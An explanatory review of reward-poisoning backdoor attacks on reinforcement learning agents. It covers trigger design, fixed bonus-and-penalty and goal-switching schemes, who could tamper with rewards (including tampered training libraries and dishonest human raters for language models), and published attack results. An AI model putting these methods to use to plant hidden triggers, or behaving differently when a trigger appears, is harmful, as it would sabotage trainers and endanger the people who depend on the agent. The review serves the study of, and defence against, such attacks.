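# Reward poisoning as a route to trigger-dependent misbehaviour in reinforcement learning

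## What is reward poisoning, and what does it mean for misbehaviour to depend on a trigger?

In reward poisoning, someone other than the trainer deliberately alters the rewards that a reinforcement learning agent learns from. Reinforcement learning trains software, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number (the reward) that scores the result, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring higher rewards. Engineers use this method for game-playing programs, robots and the later stages of training large language models. The reward is the agent's main guide to what its trainer wants, so whoever can change the reward can change what the agent learns to do.

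An attacker can tamper with the reward only when a chosen signal is visible, such as a small patch of pixels in the corner of a camera image. The agent can then stay competent the rest of the time and misbehave when the signal appears. The signal is called the trigger, and the hidden behaviour it switches on is called a backdoor (many papers call it a trojan). *TrojDRL* (2019) was among the first papers to plant one in an agent driven by a deep neural network, using Atari video games. Researchers have since reported backdoors in simulated driving, bitcoin trading and, in 2026, physical robots.

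### A robot crossing a room

In a simple example, a robot has to cross a room to reach a door, and an open stairwell runs along the room's left side. At each time step the robot observes a *state* (here, what its camera shows), picks an *action* (forward or left) and receives a *reward*, which is 1 for reaching the door and 0 for anything else. Each attempt from start to finish is an *episode*, and rolling into the stairwell ends it with a reward of 0. The robot's *policy*, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability that it picks action $a$ in state $s$. In current systems, a neural network with adjustable parameters $\theta$ computes those probabilities.

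Trainers usually want a reward now to count for more than the same reward later, so they shrink later rewards by a *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The discounted total is the *return*, which Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *UNIDOOR*, write as

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t .$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a robot three steps from the door that walks straight there earns $0 + 0 + 0.9^2 \times 1 = 0.81$. If it wastes one step on the way, it earns 0.729. Real test environments are often not much more complex. *Backdoors in DRL* (Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues, 2025) uses LavaWorld in its experiments, a grid where the agent sees a seven-by-seven patch of squares and must find the one gap in a line of lava. An agent that reaches the goal at step $t$ of a permitted $T$ receives a reward of $1 - 0.9\,t/T$, so delay reduces the reward there too.

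The value $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the agent's expected return from state $s$ onwards if it follows policy $\pi$. The value $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is its expected return from $s$ if it first takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$. Their difference, $A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$, is the *advantage*, which measures how much better $a$ is than the policy's average behaviour in $s$.

Suppose the robot, three steps from the door, goes forward with probability 0.8 and left with probability 0.2, and makes no mistakes afterwards. Then going forward is worth 0.81, going left is worth 0, and the state is worth $0.8 \times 0.81 = 0.648$. The advantage of going forward is 0.162, and the advantage of going left is −0.648.

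Learning consists of acting on those advantages. A policy-gradient method, the family to which most of the algorithms in this field belong, changes the parameters after each sampled action by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \, A^{\pi}(s,a)\, \nabla_{\theta} \log \pi_{\theta}(a \mid s),$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. The gradient term points in the direction that makes the action just taken more probable. A positive advantage moves the parameters that way and a negative one moves them the opposite way. So when the robot happens to go forward, forward becomes likelier; when it falls down the stairs, left becomes less likely, and forward gains again because the probabilities must sum to one. (Deep Q-networks, the main alternative, learn $Q$ itself and choose the action with the highest estimate. They depend on the reward just as heavily.)

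Now suppose an attacker stamps a yellow square onto the camera image at that same spot and overwrites the reward for that one step with 1 if the robot goes left and −1 if it goes forward.

| | Clean image | Yellow square, altered reward |
|---|---|---|
| $Q$ of forward | 0.81 | −1 + 0.81 = −0.19 |
| $Q$ of left | 0 | 1 |
| $V$ of the state | 0.648 | 0.048 |
| Advantage of forward | 0.162 | −0.238 |
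| Advantage of left | −0.648 | 0.952 |

The signs have flipped, so the same update rule that taught the robot to avoid the stairs now teaches it to seek them, even though the attacker has not changed the learning algorithm. The yellow square makes the two images different inputs, so one network can learn opposite responses to them. Attacks on the reward vary widely in what values they insert and when, but they all work by making the wrong action look advantageous.

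### What counts as a backdoor

Write $M$ for the original task, $\pi$ for an agent trained honestly on it and $\pi^{+}$ for the poisoned agent. Let $\delta$ be the function that adds the trigger to a state, so that $\delta(s)$ is a triggered state ("poisoned state" in several papers), and let $a^{+}$ be the target action, the one the attacker wants to see whenever the trigger is present. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, give the attacker two aims:

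$$\max \; \mathbb{E}_{s \in S}\big[\pi^{+}(a^{+} \mid \delta(s))\big] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min \; \mathbb{E}_{s \in S}\big[\,|V^{M}_{\pi^{+}}(s) - V^{M}_{\pi}(s)|\,\big].$$

The left-hand formula expresses the attacker's goal of obedience, which is a high probability of the target action in triggered states, whatever the underlying state. The right-hand formula expresses the goal of stealth, which is as small a gap as possible between the two agents' expected returns in $M$, with the original rewards and no trigger. If the gap is small, an owner who tests the agent by its score and never encounters the trigger will find little wrong with it.

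Requiring an exact match with the target makes no sense when actions are continuous, like a steering angle. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) therefore count an action as a hit if every component is within 0.2 of the target.

Neither formula requires the triggered behaviour to be harmful. The older definition in *TrojDRL* required the agent's performance to fall as far as possible once the trigger appears. It also required an agent trained without poisoning to perform about equally well with and without the trigger. Otherwise, the trigger might lower performance simply by blocking the camera's view. The later formulation instead requires the agent to take the attacker's chosen action when the trigger appears, and leaves it to the attacker to choose a harmful one.

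The definition of stealth is also debatable. Two agents can earn the same return but behave differently, as when two robots pass a table on opposite sides and reach the door at the same time. Ma and colleagues use a stricter standard that compares the two agents' action probabilities directly. They also distinguish backdoors that force one action, such as a sharp turn at a chosen moment, from backdoors that switch on a whole policy, such as redirecting a car from a school to a hospital by any route.

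*BehaviorGuard* (2026) distinguishes instant triggers, such as a patch three pixels square, from sequential ones, such as a particular run of actions over four time steps. Mathematical proofs about backdoors usually assume that triggered states never arise naturally, because a state that did would carry two conflicting rewards, the trainer's and the attacker's. Ashcraft and colleagues study in-distribution triggers, which break this assumption because they can occur in the environment anyway. The attacker can therefore present the trigger without intercepting the data that passes from the sensor to the network. Having to intercept that data is a real constraint on attacks against physical robots. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) describes printable triggers for a small wheeled robot, the TurtleBot3, where the attacker can influence only some of the inputs.

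### Obedience is not damage

Three measures help evaluate these attacks. The *attack success rate* is how often the agent does what the attacker wants when the trigger is present. The *clean return*, which several papers call "benign return", is the total reward the trained agent earns on its real task without the trigger. The *triggered return* is what it earns on that task when the trigger is present, as measured by the original reward function. Papers tend to report the first two. Cui, Han and colleagues (2024) argue in *BadRL* that the success rate is not enough on its own in reinforcement learning, and they add the percentage by which the return falls under the trigger.

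The robot example shows why they are right. Suppose the attacker flashes the yellow square once and the robot takes the target action. If that action is "wait", the return drops from 0.81 to 0.729. If it is "forward", the robot loses no return. If it is "left", the robot falls down the stairs. The attack's success rate is 100% in all three cases, but the harm depends on whether the action is bad in that particular state, whether the agent can undo it, and how often the trigger appears.

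The usual way of measuring success makes the problem worse. In *SleeperNets*, the experimenters first let the agent play an episode without the trigger, then added the trigger to every recorded observation and computed the probability of the target action in each. This measurement leaves out what happens after the agent takes the target action. In one test task, the agent traded bitcoin on data from the 2020–2024 boom, and the target action was a full bet against bitcoin. The attack reached a success rate of 100%, but *SleeperNets* notes that the agent can correct the mistake the next day, which limits its exposure to a single day's price change.

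It is hard to find a measured case of an agent that always takes the target action under the trigger and loses no return, partly because attackers in these experiments choose harmful actions. But the loss does not depend only on how often the agent takes the target action. Cui and colleagues' Atari agents with 100% attack success lost between 58% and 100% of their return under the trigger. In *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025) tried two attacks of their own on the game Space Invaders. One produced the target action only 23% of the time and cut the return by 78%, while the other produced it every time and cut the return by 73%. Presumably the trigger disrupted the first agent's play in ways unrelated to the target action.

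Even the return measured with the trigger present may not reveal the harm. Some agents are trained under safety limits, with harms such as collisions counted in a separate running total called the cost. *PNAct* (2025) judges a backdoor in such an agent by whether the trigger makes it break the safety limit, and treats an unchanged reward as part of the attack's stealth. If the trigger made a robot break its limit by running over a person's foot, but the robot still reached the door on time, the attack would count as a success with no drop in return.

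### Who could alter a reward

Whether reward poisoning is a practical worry depends on who can change the rewards. *TrojDRL* considers two possible attackers. The first works for an outside provider, hired by a company that lacks the hardware to train the agent itself, and can change states, actions and rewards at every step. The second is the maker of the environment in which the client trains the agent. This attacker controls what the agent sees and what reward it gets, but cannot override its actions, and has to work while the client watches the training run.

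Rathbun, Lin and colleagues point out a problem with the second scenario. MuJoCo and PyBullet, two common robotics simulators, take in actions and return states, and the victim's own code computes the reward. The maker of such a simulator can neither change the reward (*write access*) nor see it (*read access*). Reward poisoning in the strict sense is then impossible, so an attacker in that position needs another method.

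*SleeperNets* assumes an intruder on the training machine, who would have both kinds of access. Vyas and colleagues doubt that this assumption is realistic outside academic work, at least where it involves directly manipulating the machine's memory. They propose an easier route, through a tampered software library. They put their attack in the rollout buffer, the component that holds an agent's recent experience until the next update, because they reason that users rarely read such code. Anyone who trains an agent with that copy gets the backdoor, and retraining from scratch with the same library restores it. As a precedent for the delivery method, they cite torchtriton, a malicious package that reached users of the machine-learning framework PyTorch, though its payload was different.

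Some agents learn only from a stored record of someone else's actions and rewards, without interacting with an environment. Whoever publishes the record can then be the attacker, and *BAFFLE* (2022) points out that almost anyone can contribute a dataset to an open-source community. Human raters can also be attackers when rewards are based on people's judgements, as they are in much of the training of language models. A dishonest rater can poison the rewards without breaking into the system, because raters already supply the scores.

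*Fox in the Henhouse* (2025) removes nearly all the attacker's privileges. The attacker is another player in a shared environment, with the same access as any ordinary participant, and plays so that the victim does well after performing a chosen sequence of actions. This fits the definition of reward poisoning only loosely, because the attacker leaves the reward function intact and changes the victim's rewards only through its own play.

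### Tampering during an episode or after it

Attackers also differ in when they can act. Training runs in two nested loops. In the inner loop, the agent moves through the environment step by step. In the outer loop, the algorithm uses the finished episodes to update the policy.

An inner-loop attacker acts while the episode is running. At step $t$, the attacker sees the state before the agent does, decides whether to add the trigger, watches the agent choose an action, and rewrites the reward for that step. Some versions also force the agent to take a particular action. The attacker cannot know how the episode will turn out. In the robot example, the attacker must set the reward at the yellow square before knowing whether the robot would have reached the door.

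An outer-loop attacker acts after the agent has played a complete episode in the untouched environment and its states, actions and rewards have been stored for the next update. The attacker reads the whole record, picks some steps, adds the trigger (such as a yellow square) to the stored observations and changes the stored rewards. The agent then learns from observations and rewards it never received during the episode. Because the attacker can see the agent's actual return, it can take that into account when setting the false rewards. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2025), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, also alter the recorded actions, so that the agent attributes good results to actions it never took.

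One research group has changed its view of how much more access the outer-loop attack needs. In 2024, Rathbun and colleagues held that it needs the same access as the inner-loop attack, which is reasonable if the attacker already has access to the training machine. By 2026, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues described the outer-loop attacker as more invasive, often needing malware that can reach the machine's working memory. The later view seems better for comparing attackers in general, because someone who builds a tampered environment can act during an episode but has no obvious way to reach the stored record.

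Either kind of attacker wants to alter as few training steps or data records as possible. The share they alter is called the *poisoning rate*. In *TrojDRL* it was 20,000 steps out of 80 million, or 0.025%.

### Three things that are easy to confuse with it

Much of the theoretical literature on reward poisoning involves no trigger. Rakhsha and Radanovic (2020), in *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, study an attacker who changes rewards or the workings of the environment so that the agent adopts a complete policy the attacker chooses. They conclude that any target policy can be taught this way under mild conditions. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines the attacker's problem as finding, among all reward functions that make the target policy the only optimal one, the one closest to the original. The poisoned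 agent behaves differently everywhere, so its owner would soon notice. For example, a robot taught to turn left would never reach the door. Rathbun and colleagues suggest the name "policy replacement" for such attacks, which would help because most papers just call them poisoning.

Adversarial inputs differ from backdoors in that the attacker does not tamper with training. Instead, the attacker takes a finished agent and computes a small disturbance to its input that makes it err. According to *SleeperNets*, this takes a lot of computation at the moment of attack, a disturbance that works on one observation often fails on the next, and applying it precisely may require direct access to the agent's sensors. With a backdoor, the attacker does the work during training and can then reuse a fixed trigger. The distinction can blur if the trigger alters information the agent acts on. For the bitcoin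 task, *SleeperNets* left the prices unchanged and added a separate on–off flag to the agent's input as the trigger. If the trigger had altered a price, the target action might have been a sensible response to the false information, and the result closer to an adversarial input than to a backdoor. The control condition from 2019 is a practical way to tell the two apart, by showing the trigger to an agent trained without poisoning and seeing whether it reacts.

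Reward poisoning also differs from reward hacking, which in today's usage involves no attacker. In reward hacking, the trainer writes a flawed reward and the agent finds a way to collect it without doing the job, like a robot that earns points for distance travelled and drives in circles. *TrojDRL*, however, uses the term for an attacker's manipulation of rewards on triggered data, and later work by Ma and colleagues and *TooBadRL* (2025) also call the tampering step of their attacks "reward hacking". A literature search for the phrase will therefore find work on both subjects. In both, the agent maximises a reward that doesn't match what its trainer wanted, but the mismatch in reward poisoning is introduced deliberately by an attacker rather than by the trainer's mistake.

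## How do fixed bonuses and penalties teach an agent to obey a trigger?

The simplest way to poison a reward is to ignore what the real reward would have been. In static reward poisoning, the attacker picks a constant $c$ before training starts. Whenever the trigger is showing, the attacker discards the environment's reward for that step and writes in $+c$ if the agent took the target action or $-c$ if it took any other. Rathbun and colleagues write the rule as

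$$R(\delta(s), a) = \begin{cases} +c & \text{if } a = a^{+} \\ -c & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The bonus and penalty do not depend on the underlying state $s$, so they are the same for a robot at the top of the stairs as for one in the middle of an empty floor. *TrojDRL* used this scheme in 2019 with $c = 1$, and later papers mostly treat it as the baseline to improve on.

### Why the attacker needs a penalty as well

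Rewarding the target action and leaving everything else alone may not be enough. A policy-gradient agent learns from advantages, so the effect depends on how the reward for the target action compares with the rewards for the others. As an example, we can use a triggered state in which the agent currently picks the target action with probability 0.2, ignoring for now whatever happens afterwards.

| Altered rewards | Value of the state | Advantage of the target action | Advantage of any other action |
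|---|---|---|---|
| +1 for every action | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| +1 for the target, 0 for others | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| +1 for the target, −1 for others | −0.6 | 1.6 | −0.4 |

If every action in a triggered state earns the same bonus, none has an advantage, and the agent learns only that triggered states are good. An attacker who can override the agent's actions could cause this problem by accident, by forcing the target action every time the trigger appears and giving a reward of 1 each time. The agent's estimate of the state's value then climbs towards 1, the target action's advantage shrinks towards zero, and the agent never sees another action turn out badly. *TrojDRL* therefore penalises the other actions.

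The middle row shows that a bonus alone can work if the other actions earn no reward. Adding the penalty doubles the difference in reward between the target action and the others, which matters if the attacker cannot raise the bonus. *TrojDRL* kept its altered rewards between −1 and 1, so the largest difference it could create was 2. The penalty also helps with an agent that already favours another action. If the agent never tries the target action, it never receives the bonus, but the penalty makes it less likely to repeat its usual action and more likely to try others.

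Some attacks use no penalty. Ma and colleagues compared several fixed reward rules on 13 combinations of task and learning algorithm. The rule of +1 and −1 produced the target action 58% of the time on average and preserved 91% of the agents' normal performance. One rule without a penalty made negative rewards positive when the agent took the target action and changed nothing else. It succeeded 30% of the time and preserved 97% of normal performance. Another added 10 to the reward for the target action. It succeeded 74% of the time but preserved only 75% of normal performance. The rules also differ in how much they change the reward, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. It suggests that a large enough bonus can replace a penalty, though the agent then does its normal task less well.

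### Three versions, tried on Atari games

In the strong version of the 2019 attack, the attacker alters states and rewards and also overrides the agent's actions. The attacker forces the target action in half of the triggered states and a different action in the other half, so the agent sees the target action rewarded as often as it sees other actions punished. An outside provider running the training could do this.

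In the weak version, the attacker adds the trigger, waits for the agent to choose an action, and then sets the reward based on that action. The maker of a training environment could do this.

In an untargeted attack, the attacker rewards random actions in triggered states instead of a single target action, hoping that the trigger will make the agent behave erratically. Rewarding all actions equally would ruin a targeted attack, but it works here because the attacker doesn't want the agent to favour any action. If the attacker also supplies the random actions, each update makes a different action slightly more likely, and the policy drifts towards choosing all actions with equal probability. *TrojDRL* reports that untargeted attacks can get past defences that assume a single target action.

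The experiments covered six Atari games. In the targeted attacks, the attacker altered only one state in every 4,000, and the trained agents took the target action 99 to 100% of the time when the trigger appeared. The untargeted attacks needed more altered states.

For the game Breakout, in which the player slides a paddle to keep a ball in the air, *TrojDRL* also measured how long the agent survived. A normal agent survived for an average of 723 steps. With the trigger showing, the average was 24 steps after the strong attack, 26 after the weak one and 20 after the untargeted one. The attacked agents showed no such drop without the trigger.

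Forcing the agent's actions made almost no difference in Breakout, probably because the game has only a few joystick moves and an exploring agent will try them all anyway. The untargeted attack has no target action, so its success rate can't be measured in the usual way, but it ended games fastest. A paddle moving at random misses the ball about as often as one pushed steadily to one side.

The agent can learn the backdoor from one altered state in 4,000, and Ma and colleagues suggest this is because the backdoor is much easier to learn than the game. The agent has to learn only one response to one signal, with no planning and no trade-offs between states. The low rate is not limited to Atari. *Angel or Demon* (2026), a study of how changes to the training method affect backdoors, describes altering less than 1% of training steps as typical.

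### How large does the bonus have to be?

The table above left out the future, which matters because an agent values an action partly for where it leads. Suppose the trigger appears for one step and is gone by the next. Let $s'_{+}$ be the state that follows the target action and $s'_{a}$ the state that follows some other action $a$. Both are ordinary states, worth whatever the agent can earn from them in the real task. From the definition of $Q$,

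$$Q(\delta(s), a^{+}) = c + \gamma V(s'_{+}), \qquad Q(\delta(s), a) = -c + \gamma V(s'_{a}).$$

The target action is the better choice only if

$$2c > \gamma \,\big[\,V(s'_{a}) - V(s'_{+})\,\big].$$

The left-hand side is the difference the attacker creates between the two rewards. The right-hand side is the future reward the agent gives up by obeying. The condition must hold for every alternative action, which it does if it holds for the best one.

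Suppose $c = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$, and the target action leads to a state worth 4 while the alternative leads to a state worth 5. By choosing the target action, the agent loses $0.99 \times (5 - 4) = 0.99$ in later reward. This is less than the difference of 2 between the bonus and the penalty, so the attack works. Including the bonus or penalty, the target action is worth 4.96 and the alternative 3.95.

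Now suppose the target action ends the game, so that the next state is worth 0 instead of 4. Obeying the trigger then gives up $0.99 \times 5 = 4.95$ in discounted future reward, which is more than the gap of 2 between the bonus and the penalty. The target action is worth 1 and the alternative is worth 3.95, so a well-trained agent ignores the trigger. The attacker would need a $c$ above 2.475 to make the agent obey.

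The attacker therefore needs the largest bonuses and penalties to teach the most harmful actions. This is rarely a problem in Atari games, where one wrong joystick move lasts a fraction of a second and usually does little harm, so a reward of 1 is enough to teach it. The condition counts only the loss from a single step, because the trigger is assumed to disappear afterwards. But a response taught with this small reward can do much more harm if the attacker later keeps the trigger on screen, because the agent repeats the wrong move. In Breakout, about 25 repeats lose the ball.

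The required bonus can also change during training. Early on, the agent earns little reward from any state, so the difference in values is small and almost any $c$ is large enough. As the agent gets better at the task, a wrong action loses it more reward. If the attacker keeps $c$ fixed, a backdoor could in principle form early and then weaken as the agent improves.

### The same constant in other tasks

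Later tests fit this picture fairly well. Rathbun and colleagues retested the weak version on agents trained with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm. It still worked on Atari games, succeeding 99.8% of the time in Breakout and 98.4% in Q*bert. The hardest task was Highway Merge, a driving simulation in which the agent should move left to make room for a vehicle joining the road, but the attack's target action was to merge right. The attack succeeded 17% of the time with $c = 30$ and 57% with $c = 40$. Rathbun and colleagues think the task was hard because merging right at the wrong moment easily causes a collision. The condition above requires a large bonus in such cases.

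Raising the constant can also damage the agent's normal performance. In Car Racing, where the target action was to turn right, going from $c = 5$ to $c = 10$ raised the attack's success rate from 18% to 73%. It also cut the agent's clean return from 96% of normal to 27%, a drop that anyone watching the training scores would have noticed.

The 73% is an average of three training runs with a standard deviation of 46.7 percentage points. Since no run can exceed 100%, a spread that wide means two runs must have been near 100% and one near 19%. Each agent seems either to have learned the backdoor or to have largely missed it. A threshold of the kind derived above could produce that pattern, but so could luck in which actions the agent tried.

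Ma and colleagues found the same trade-off when they planted 38 different backdoors in six standard control tasks and varied the fixed reward. A larger reward made agents obey the trigger more but perform worse at their normal task, and no single value worked in every case.

The constant 1 was too small in some tasks and too large in others. In Lunar Lander, the attack succeeded only 41% of the time and did almost no damage to normal performance. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, it succeeded 99.5% of the time but left the agent with 44% of its normal performance. An attacker can search for a better constant by trial and error, but that means repeating the training many times, which an intruder in someone else's training run may not be able to do. Rathbun and colleagues also proved, with two small counterexamples, that no constant can guarantee both obedience and stealth in every task.

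### Should the attacker force the action?

In Breakout, the weak attack could rely on the agent to try the target action on its own, but this is less reliable when actions are continuous. Ma and colleagues count an action as a match if it falls within a distance of 0.05 of the target. For a single control that ranges from −1 to 1, a random choice lands that close about 5% of the time. With two such controls, the rate drops to about 0.2%, and robots often have more than two. If the agent almost never performs the target action, it will rarely receive the bonus, however large it is.

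Ma and colleagues tested this by removing the forced actions from their attack, which also adjusts its rewards during training. The success rate fell from 89% to 42% in robot simulations with continuous controls and from 53% to 10% in a set of multi-agent tasks. In the six standard control tasks, it fell only from 86% to 84%.

They also advise against forcing the action every time. If every altered example shows the target action, the agent gets no information about where the rewarded behaviour ends. The strong attack of 2019 avoided this problem by forcing a different action in half of its triggered states.

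Rathbun and colleagues disagreed in 2024, arguing that forced actions are easier to detect, make the learned policy more conservative and are unnecessary for a successful attack. They tested tasks in which the agent chose from a finite list of actions, including some where they had divided a continuous control into discrete options. The two findings are compatible if the benefit of forcing actions depends on how often the agent tries the target action unaided. *Angel or Demon* cites later work by Rathbun's group, alongside work by Ma and colleagues, for the view that altering actions can help when the agent rarely tries a continuous target action, so the disagreement seems to have narrowed.

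### Choosing a better trigger

*TooBadRL* keeps the fixed bonus and focuses mainly on designing the trigger, which earlier attackers had often chosen by hand. In its tasks, the agent's input is a short list of numbers, such as joint angles and speeds, and the trigger is a particular value written into one of them. The attacker must choose when to start the attack, which number to change and what value to give it.

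The attack starts late in training. When the attacker added triggers to Hopper from the first training step, the agent soon obeyed them, but its normal performance stayed near zero. Ma and colleagues had already delayed their attack because obeying the trigger is easy to learn and tends to keep the agent from learning the harder normal task. *TooBadRL* chooses when to start automatically. It compares the agent's latest batch of scores with the previous one, using a paired statistical test, and starts the attack once the improvement is no longer significant.

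With the suggested batches of five scores and the usual 5% threshold, an improvement counts as significant only if it appears in all five pairs, so a single bad evaluation can end the waiting period. The period can also end before the agent has started to learn, because its scores are flat then too.

To pick the number, the attack estimates how much each input contributes to the agent's decisions and chooses the most influential one. It makes these estimates by replacing various combinations of inputs with their average values, measuring how the output changes, and dividing the credit using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a joint result among players. To pick the value, it starts from the middle of the permitted range and follows the gradient of the agent's network towards the value that makes the target action most likely.

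During the rest of training, the attacker inserts this trigger at intervals and periodically overrides the agent's choice with the target action. The interval shortens if the agent is obeying too rarely and lengthens if its normal performance suffers. When the target action occurs, the attacker replaces the reward with a large bonus $r_h$. Other actions keep their natural reward $r(s,a)$, with no penalty. By the same reasoning as before, the target action wins if

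$$r_h - r(s,a) > \gamma \,\big[\,V(s'_{a}) - V(s'_{+})\,\big].$$

*TooBadRL* suggests setting $r_h$ to the largest reward seen during the waiting period, so that it looks normal. This could fail in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart and earns 1 for every step the pole stays up, because the largest reward is also the usual one and the target action would earn no more reward than any other. The reported success rate with PPO is nevertheless 99.99%. If the experiment used that setting, the agent's obedience must have come from the forced actions or from the trigger's effect on the network.

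The comparison below averages the published results over the nine test tasks. Normal performance is the agent's score without the trigger, scaled so that 100% is the best observed score.

| Training algorithm | Attack success, *TooBadRL* | Attack success, *TrojDRL* | Normal performance, *TooBadRL* | Normal performance, *TrojDRL* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 94% | 77% | 90% | 81% |
| TRPO | 78% | 60% | 91% | 78% |
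| A2C | 63% | 45% | 69% | 57% |

The newer attack does better on both attack success and normal performance with all three algorithms (TRPO and A2C are also policy-gradient methods), but the improvement is uneven. With PPO, attack success rose from 51% to 95% in Acrobot, a task about swinging a jointed pendulum upwards, and from 34% to 87% in Lunar Lander. In Hopper, the older attack already succeeded 99% of the time, but normal performance rose from 61% to 94%.

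Some headline figures in *TooBadRL* need correcting. The introduction gives an attack success rate of 0.9994 for Acrobot, but that number is the harmonic mean of attack success and normal performance, from a separate set of runs. The success rate in the main comparison is 0.948. For Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, the paper reports an average success rate of 0.83 across the three algorithms and calls it the highest of any method, but the three results average 0.73, slightly below the older attack's 0.75.

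The choice of value greatly affects the results in the paper's tests. In Hopper, the combined score was 0.98 with the optimised value, 0.73 with the midpoint of the observed range and 0.16 with a random value. Finding the optimised value requires computing gradients through the agent's network, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of an attacker who doesn't know how that network is built.

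The search also makes it harder to distinguish a backdoor from an adversarial input, because it looks for a trigger value that already pushes a normally trained agent towards the target action before the attacker alters any rewards. This probably helps the poisoning, since the agent tries the target action more often and so receives the bonus more often. But some of the measured success may not come from the altered rewards, and the 2019 control of showing the trigger to an unpoisoned agent would measure how much.

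## What happens when the corrupted reward changes the agent's goal instead of rewarding one action?

An attacker can also change which outcome earns the reward, rather than rewarding individual actions. When the trigger is visible during training, the agent earns its reward for a different outcome, such as reaching the stairwell instead of the door. The agent must then learn two tasks, and only the trigger indicates which one applies.

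Suppose the robot stands four steps from the stairwell, with the yellow square in view for the whole episode. The attacker gives a reward of 1 for rolling into the stairwell and 0 for reaching the door. With $\gamma = 0.9$, driving straight to the stairwell is worth $0.9^3 = 0.729$. If a table blocks the way and the detour adds two steps, the stairwell is still worth $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$, while the door is worth nothing, so the robot learns to drive around the table. A robot that had learned to go left whenever it sees the square would push against the table. Rathbun and colleagues use "action-level" for attacks that teach such a fixed response, whatever its consequences.

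If a share $p$ of the training episodes contain the trigger, the agent in effect maximises

$$(1-p)\;\mathbb{E}\big[G \mid \text{no trigger}\big] \;+\; p\;\mathbb{E}\big[\bar{G} \mid \text{trigger}\big],$$

where $G$ is the return under the trainer's reward and $\bar{G}$ the return under the attacker's.

The attacker also no longer needs a large bonus. Under static reward poisoning, the normal rewards resume once the trigger disappears, so the bonus has to outweigh the future reward the agent gives up by obeying the trigger. If the altered reward lasts until the episode ends, the agent has no normal future reward to give up, and a reward of 1 can train it to pursue even a fatal outcome.

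Changing the goal usually requires more poisoned data because the agent has much more to learn. *TrojDRL* taught an agent a single target action by altering one state in 4,000, whereas attackers who change the goal typically put the trigger in 10 to 20% of the training data.

*PolicyGuard* (2026), a paper on defences, defines a backdoored agent as one that follows a winning policy until the trigger appears and then switches to a losing one. In *BACKDOORL* (2021), which deals with two-player contests, the attacker trains the two policies separately, one to win and the other to minimise the original reward so that it loses as fast as possible. A single network then learns to imitate both.

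### Early versions, 2019 to 2021

In *Design of Intentional Backdoors in Sequential Models*, Yang, Iyer and colleagues (2019) used an agent that crossed a grid full of holes and saw only the squares next to it. The trainer wanted it to reach the top right corner, and the attacker wanted it to reach the top left. The trigger was a coloured patch that appeared for a single time step. The agent's rewards followed the trainer's goal until the patch appeared and the attacker's goal afterwards. The agent used an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a memory from one step to the next, so it could keep responding to the trigger after it disappeared.

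The values in some of the memory cells changed when the trigger appeared and did not change back. When the experimenters changed those values by hand, the agent switched destinations but still avoided the holes. The agent seems to have stored its destination separately from its skill at crossing the grid, so it did not have to relearn everything for the attacker's task.

The backdoored agents took longer to train than normal ones but performed about as well. With the trigger, one of them reached the attacker's corner 99% of the time on a 19-by-19 grid with 19 holes, but only 55% of the time on a 7-by-7 grid with seven holes. The backdoor could also switch on by accident. On an empty 23-by-23 grid with no trigger, the agent went to the attacker's corner in all 1,000 trials. An empty grid is the same every time, so this was one mistake repeated, but an owner could have come across it by chance.

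The next experiment came from TrojAI, a backdoor research programme funded by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. In *The TrojAI Software Framework*, Karra, Ashcraft and Fendley (2020) trained an agent on the Atari game Boxing, using ten copies of the game in parallel. In two of the copies, they multiplied every reward by −1 and inserted a trigger by adding 100 to each number the agent read from the game's memory, wrapping around at 256. Over 100 games, the trained agent's mean return was 52.22 without the trigger and −62.69 with it. Random play in Boxing scores close to zero, so garbled inputs alone are unlikely to explain such heavy losses, and the agent had apparently learned to lose when the trigger was present.

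Ashcraft and Karra (2021), in *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers*, described this procedure as multitask learning, an established problem in which one network learns several jobs at once. They thought the attacker mainly has to balance the two jobs, and found that the right mix of clean and triggered data was often critical. They also tested a grid world where the trigger was a line of lava squares meeting another line to form a cross or a T. The agent reached the goal in 97 of 100 episodes without the trigger and walked into the lava pattern in 94 of 100 episodes with it. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024), by a different team, used the same environment to train a backdoored agent.

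Ashcraft and Karra's third example shows sabotage that would be hard to produce with a single target action. In the game Pursuit, several agents cooperate to surround a fleeing one. Ashcraft and Karra retrained one pursuer so that, when the trigger was present, it earned a reward for being one step away from completing the circle and a penalty for completing it. The agent learned to keep getting within one step of completing the circle without doing so.

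### Four environments from 2025

The most detailed study of these attacks is *Backdoors in DRL*, in which Ashcraft and colleagues trained well over a thousand backdoored agents in four environments. They assumed that the attacker fully controlled training. Three of the environments were grid worlds, and for each of these they ran ten copies in parallel and poisoned two.

In LavaWorld, the grid with a single gap in its line of lava, the trigger multiplies every number in the agent's observation by a constant, or adds a constant to it. When the trigger is present, the agent earns its reward for entering lava and nothing for reaching the goal. The agent can only move forward, turn left or turn right, so no single action always takes it into the lava. If the target action were "turn left", the agent would spin on the spot.

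The printed formula for the altered reward does not match that description. It reads

$$\bar{R}(s_t) = \begin{cases} 1 - R(s_t) & \text{if the trigger is present and } R(s_t) > 0 \\ R(s_t) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

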